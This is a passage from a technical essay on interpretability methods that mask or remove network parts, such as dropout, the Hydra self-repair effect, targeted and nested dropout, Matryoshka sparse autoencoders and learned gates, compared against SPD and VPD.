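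Dropout can still make individual units removable by spreading a signal across many of them. Suppose a network should output 1 on some input, and dropout removes each unit half the time during training and doubles the output of the rest, so that the average output is right. If one unit carries the whole signal, the output is either 0 or 2, and the squared error is 1. If ten units each carry a tenth of the signal, the average squared error is only 0.1, so training favours spreading the signal out. Removing one of the ten units after training then changes the output by just 0.1. Removing all ten destroys the signal, but dropout does this in only about one training case out of 1,024.

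SPD can't add backups, because the target model's weights are frozen. If the target model sends a signal through a single unit, the parts have to add up to weights that do the same. SPD can safely mark a part as unimportant on an input only if the target model already works without it on that input.

Dropout also discourages parts from cancelling each other. If one unit contributes +1 and another −1, a dropout rate of 0.5 removes exactly one of them in half of all training cases, which makes the output wrong. Networks trained with dropout therefore tend to have more redundancy and less cancellation.

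### Networks that repair themselves

Networks can also develop backups without dropout. Wang and colleagues (2022) found attention heads in GPT-2-small that took over when other heads were removed, and suggested that dropout was the cause. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout.

They measured each layer's importance in two ways, using 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is how much a layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top prediction. The total effect is how much that score changes when the layer's output is replaced with its output on a different prompt and later layers can respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer can also disrupt the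 layers after it.

When a middle layer was removed, the rest of the network restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer that directly contributed 1.0 would lower the score by only about 0.3. Some of the restored score came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the top prediction and lowered it less after the removal.

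A network can therefore use a part that is largely removable. In an extreme case, one part supplies the whole signal and a backup supplies whatever is missing. The backup does nothing in the intact network, but it keeps the output unchanged when the first part is removed. SPD could mark the backup as important and the first part as unimportant. No permitted mask would then change the output, although the intact network uses only the first part.

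The repair McGrath and colleagues measured was incomplete, so removing a layer still had some effect. They also removed whole layers, which are much larger than SPD's subcomponents. It is unclear why a network would learn to repair damage that never occurs in use. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break parts of a network by accident, which would reward robustness much as dropout does, but they call this conjecture.

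Cancellation also occurs in ordinary language models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the outputs of neighbouring layers in seven model families. In five of them, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, so if the two outputs have equal magnitude, the second cancels about a fifth of the first.

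The correction also grows and shrinks with the output it corrects. Suppose a layer writes 1.0 and the next subtracts 0.2, leaving 0.8. Halving the first layer's output would leave about 0.4, because the correction halves too. Removing only the correction would leave 1.0 instead of 0.8. As with the earlier cancelling pair, this error appears only when the two are masked separately.

Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, and suggest that the dropout in these models may be the reason. This would fit with the fact that dropout tends to discourage cancellation. But the model families differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence.

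### Removing during training what will be pruned later

Dropout can prepare a network for pruning, which means permanently deleting some of its weights or units to make it smaller. Ordinary dropout prepares the network for random deletions, while pruning usually deletes the smallest weights. Gomez, Zhang and colleagues therefore applied dropout only to the weights they expected to prune (*Learning Sparse Networks Using Targeted Dropout*, 2019).

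At each step, targeted dropout selects the fraction γ of weights with the smallest magnitudes and drops each of them with probability α. The chance of removal depends on the weight but not on the input. With γ = 75% and α = 50%, the method drops 37.5% of all weights on average. A selected weight is still present half the time, so, unlike a component outside APD's top k, it can grow and leave the selected group if it is useful.

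Gomez and colleagues explain the effect using a network whose output is the average of two subnetworks, each of which can give the right answer alone. Ordinary dropout favors keeping both. Targeted dropout disturbs only the subnetwork with smaller weights, which adds noise to the output. Training can reduce this noise by shrinking that subnetwork's contribution to zero, so that the output depends only on the other one and the unused subnetwork can be removed.

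They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, using a network with only ten hidden units. They then deleted the smallest 75% of the weights:

| Training | Accuracy before pruning | Accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 38.11% | 26.13% |
| Targeted dropout | 40.09% | 40.14% |

Accuracy was low in both cases because the network was so small, but targeted dropout made the weights removable. On a much deeper image network, Gomez and colleagues report deleting 99% of the weights and losing less than 4% in accuracy. Training removes random subsets of the small weights, which gives some protection against pairs of them that cancel out. The accuracy figures don't measure this protection, because the tests delete all the chosen weights together.

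LayerDrop, described in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (2019), drops whole layers at random while a transformer trains, so that people can later remove layers to get a model of the depth they need. The shallower models performed well on a range of text tasks. LayerDrop is useful for saving computation, but we can learn little from it about what a layer does in an ordinary network, because training with LayerDrop produces a different network.

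### Keeping only the first m features

Some methods put parts in a fixed order and always remove them from the end. Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014), in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, did this with autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a code and then reconstruct the input from it. On each training example, nested dropout draws a number m, keeps the first m units of the code and drops the rest. The chance of drawing m is

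P(m) = ρᵐ⁻¹(1 − ρ),

where ρ is between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.9, training keeps only the first unit in 10% of draws and more than 50 units in about 0.5%. The 100th unit is present in only about 0.003% of draws, so it would learn very slowly. Rippel and colleagues therefore freeze the early units once they have settled and continue training the later ones.

In nested dropout, the first units have to be useful alone, while later units can rely on the earlier ones. Suppose two-dimensional data have a variance of 4 in one direction and 1 in the perpendicular direction. An autoencoder with two units can reconstruct the data perfectly using any pair of perpendicular axes. If only the first unit remains, the average squared error is 1 when its axis follows the direction of greater variance, but 2.5 when its axis is at 45 degrees to that direction. Nested dropout therefore favours aligning the first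 unit with the direction of greater variance.

Rippel and colleagues proved that this holds generally for autoencoders with a linear decoder whose columns are perpendicular and of length 1. The best solution is then exactly the one given by principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most and ranks them. This solution has the lowest possible error at every cut-off, so minimising the average error also minimises the error for each removal, which is not guaranteed for SPD.

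However, the lowest possible error can still be large, because dropping the later units loses information. The guarantee also covers only removals from the end of the list. The ordering is useful when some loss is acceptable. For example, Rippel and colleagues could search a database of a million entries with 2,048-bit codes by reading only as many bits as they needed. They found similar entries in about 200 microseconds, 15,000 times faster than checking every entry.

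Matryoshka sparse autoencoders use the same ordering to interpret language models. The language model stays frozen, and only the autoencoder trains. In a large sparse autoencoder, a specific feature can take over part of a general one. For example, a feature for female names may stop responding to "Lily" once there is a separate feature for that name. This is called feature absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, discourage it by requiring the first m features to reconstruct the activations without the rest, for several values of m:

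L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x is the activation vector and x̂ₘ is its reconstruction from the first m features. The training loss also includes a standard auxiliary term. If the first m features include the general feature but not the one for "Lily", x̂ₘ gets worse when the general feature fails to activate where it should.

The main version resembles nested dropout but removes nothing at random. For Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues fixed m at five sizes: 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. In a toy experiment, they drew ten sizes at random for each batch, always including the full size. On Gemma-2-2B, random sizes did about as well as fixed ones or slightly worse, so the benefit seems to come from the nesting rather than the randomness.

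With an average of 40 active features, the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard one. It explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for the standard version. Bussmann and colleagues also found that removing individual features chosen for a particular concept affected other concepts less than it did with standard autoencoders. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs. Separate runs of VPD also agree only modestly.

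### Random gates on frozen networks

The methods most similar to SPD learn a gate for each part of a frozen network. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the part, like a mask. Training the gates directly can leave them stuck at intermediate values, so several methods draw them from a distribution and train the distribution instead.

The most common choice is the hard-concrete distribution, which researchers first used for pruning. For each part, training adjusts a number θ, and the gate z is calculated from a uniform random number u:

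s = σ( (log(u/(1 − u)) + θ) / β )

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β controls how often the gate takes intermediate values. The second line stretches the range slightly and then clips it, so the gate is often exactly 0 or 1. With β = 2/3 and θ = 0, the gate is 0 in 17% of draws, 1 in 17%, and in between in the rest. Raising θ to 3 makes the gate 1 in 80% of draws and 0 in 1%. A penalty on the probability that the gate is above 0 lowers θ, much as SPD's importance penalty lowers importances.

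Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used these gates to find out what BERT, an early language model, had learned about grammar. They froze BERT's weights and trained the gates together with a new output layer on a grammatical task. The resulting subnetwork scored 86.86 on working out the grammatical structure of sentences, compared with 76.65 for the usual method, which trains a small extra network on BERT's activations.

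A weakness of this approach is that choosing which weights to keep, together with training the output layer, can create an ability that the original network didn't have. When Cao and colleagues replaced BERT's layers with random ones but kept its word embeddings, the method still labelled parts of speech with 87.53% accuracy, compared with 93.39% for the real BERT. Much of that accuracy probably comes from the embeddings, since many words are usually the same part of speech wherever they appear, but it was still 71.53% when the embeddings were random too. Cao and colleagues say their method is less able than the usual one to learn a task by itself, but it scored lower on randomised models in only three of six comparisons.

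*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) applies the method and then uses a threshold to set every gate to 0 or 1, so the final test covers a single combination of removals. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021) uses the gates to choose what to change instead of what to keep. It looks for the fewest neurons that have to be altered to switch a prediction, such as from one verb form to another.

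Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed a simpler way to draw the gates, called uniform gradient sampling. They placed a gate on every edge, a connection that carries one component's output to a later component. Each edge has an estimated probability θ of belonging to the circuit. With w = θ(1 − θ), the gate is

- uniform between 0 and 1 with probability w,
- exactly 1 with probability θ − w/2,
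- exactly 0 with probability 1 − θ − w/2.

At θ = 0.5, a quarter of the draws are uniform and the rest are split evenly between 0 and 1. At θ = 0.9, 9% are uniform, 85.5% are 1 and 5.5% are 0. Training uses only the uniform draws to estimate how the output's error changes with the gate, so it concentrates on edges whose status is uncertain.

The method was tested on GPT-2-small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". It found a circuit with 385 edges and a KL divergence of 0.22 from the full model. An older method, which tries removing edges one at a time, needed about twice as many edges for a similar result.

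Both kinds of random gate differ from SPD in two ways. First, a part's gate has the same distribution on every input in the task, so the part can't be marked as needed for one sentence and unneeded for the next. Second, the randomness fades as training pushes the gates toward open or closed. For example, a hard-concrete gate with θ = −5 is exactly 0 in 97% of draws. If two parts cancel each other and both have θ = −5, both gates are closed in about 94% of draws, and the error is then zero. Lowering θ further reduces both the error and the penalty, so training can discard the pair. In SPD, the masks of unimportant parts never stop varying, so the pair keeps causing errors however low its predicted importance is.

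In the more recent *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) learned gates without drawing them at random. They gave each attention head in four Llama 3 models (1 to 8 billion parameters) one gate for a whole task. After an initial fit, they trained the gates twice more, once with a small push towards 1 and once with a small push towards 0. A head helps with the task if its gate stays high both times, and interferes if its gate stays low both times. If the gate moves in the direction of each push, the task doesn't need that head.

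This definition of an unneeded head resembles SPD's, since the head can be either present or absent. But the two fits cover only two combinations of heads, one with as many as possible and one with as few as possible. Nam and colleagues also repeated the procedure with ten random seeds. On a grammar task, 68.5% of the heads in the largest model were marked as helpful in at least one run, but only 1.4% in all ten. On mathematics, the figures were 75.0% and 25.3%. They conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that can do the same task. A head may therefore be removable in one run only because that run kept another head that can replace it.

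### Which removals did researchers test?

| Method | Does training change the network? | What the chance of removal depends on | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Yes | Neither part nor input | Full network, with nothing removed |
| Targeted dropout | Yes | Size of the weight or unit | Smallest weights or units removed together |
| Nested dropout | Yes | Position in the code | Later units removed at different cut-offs |
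| Matryoshka autoencoders | Only the autoencoder | Position in the list, usually with fixed cut-offs | All features kept, or features for one concept removed |
| Subnetwork probing | Only a new output layer | The part | Everything outside one subnetwork removed |
| Uniform gradient sampling | No | The edge | Everything outside one circuit removed |
| SPD and VPD | No | The part and the input | Random masks, and worst-case masks for VPD |

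Of the tests in this table, only VPD's use an optimiser to search for the most damaging combination. Methods with a fixed order need one less, because a code with 100 units has only 100 cut-offs, and researchers can check them all. A worst-case test would be easy to set up for circuits found with learned gates. Bushnaq and colleagues expect most of these circuits to fail it, but the examples in the VPD paper don't use hard-concrete gates or uniform gradient sampling.

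Li and Janson defend almost the opposite standard. They replace each removed component's output with a constant chosen to do as little damage as possible. They argue that removal can hurt a network by deleting information it needs or by inserting misleading information. Replacing the output with zero or a value from another prompt may do both, but only damage from deleting needed information shows that the component was important. For circuits with 1,000 edges on the task about Mary and John, their constants gave a KL divergence 62% lower than average values did, and 88% lower than values from random other prompts.

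This works well for measuring how much a task depends on the information a component carries, but less well for finding everything the intact model relies on, because the constants are tuned to make the remaining circuit work. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) argues that a set of prompts has no single best circuit until researchers specify how they remove the other parts and measure the result. Two methods can therefore give different answers about whether a part is removable, even when both analyse the same frozen network correctly.
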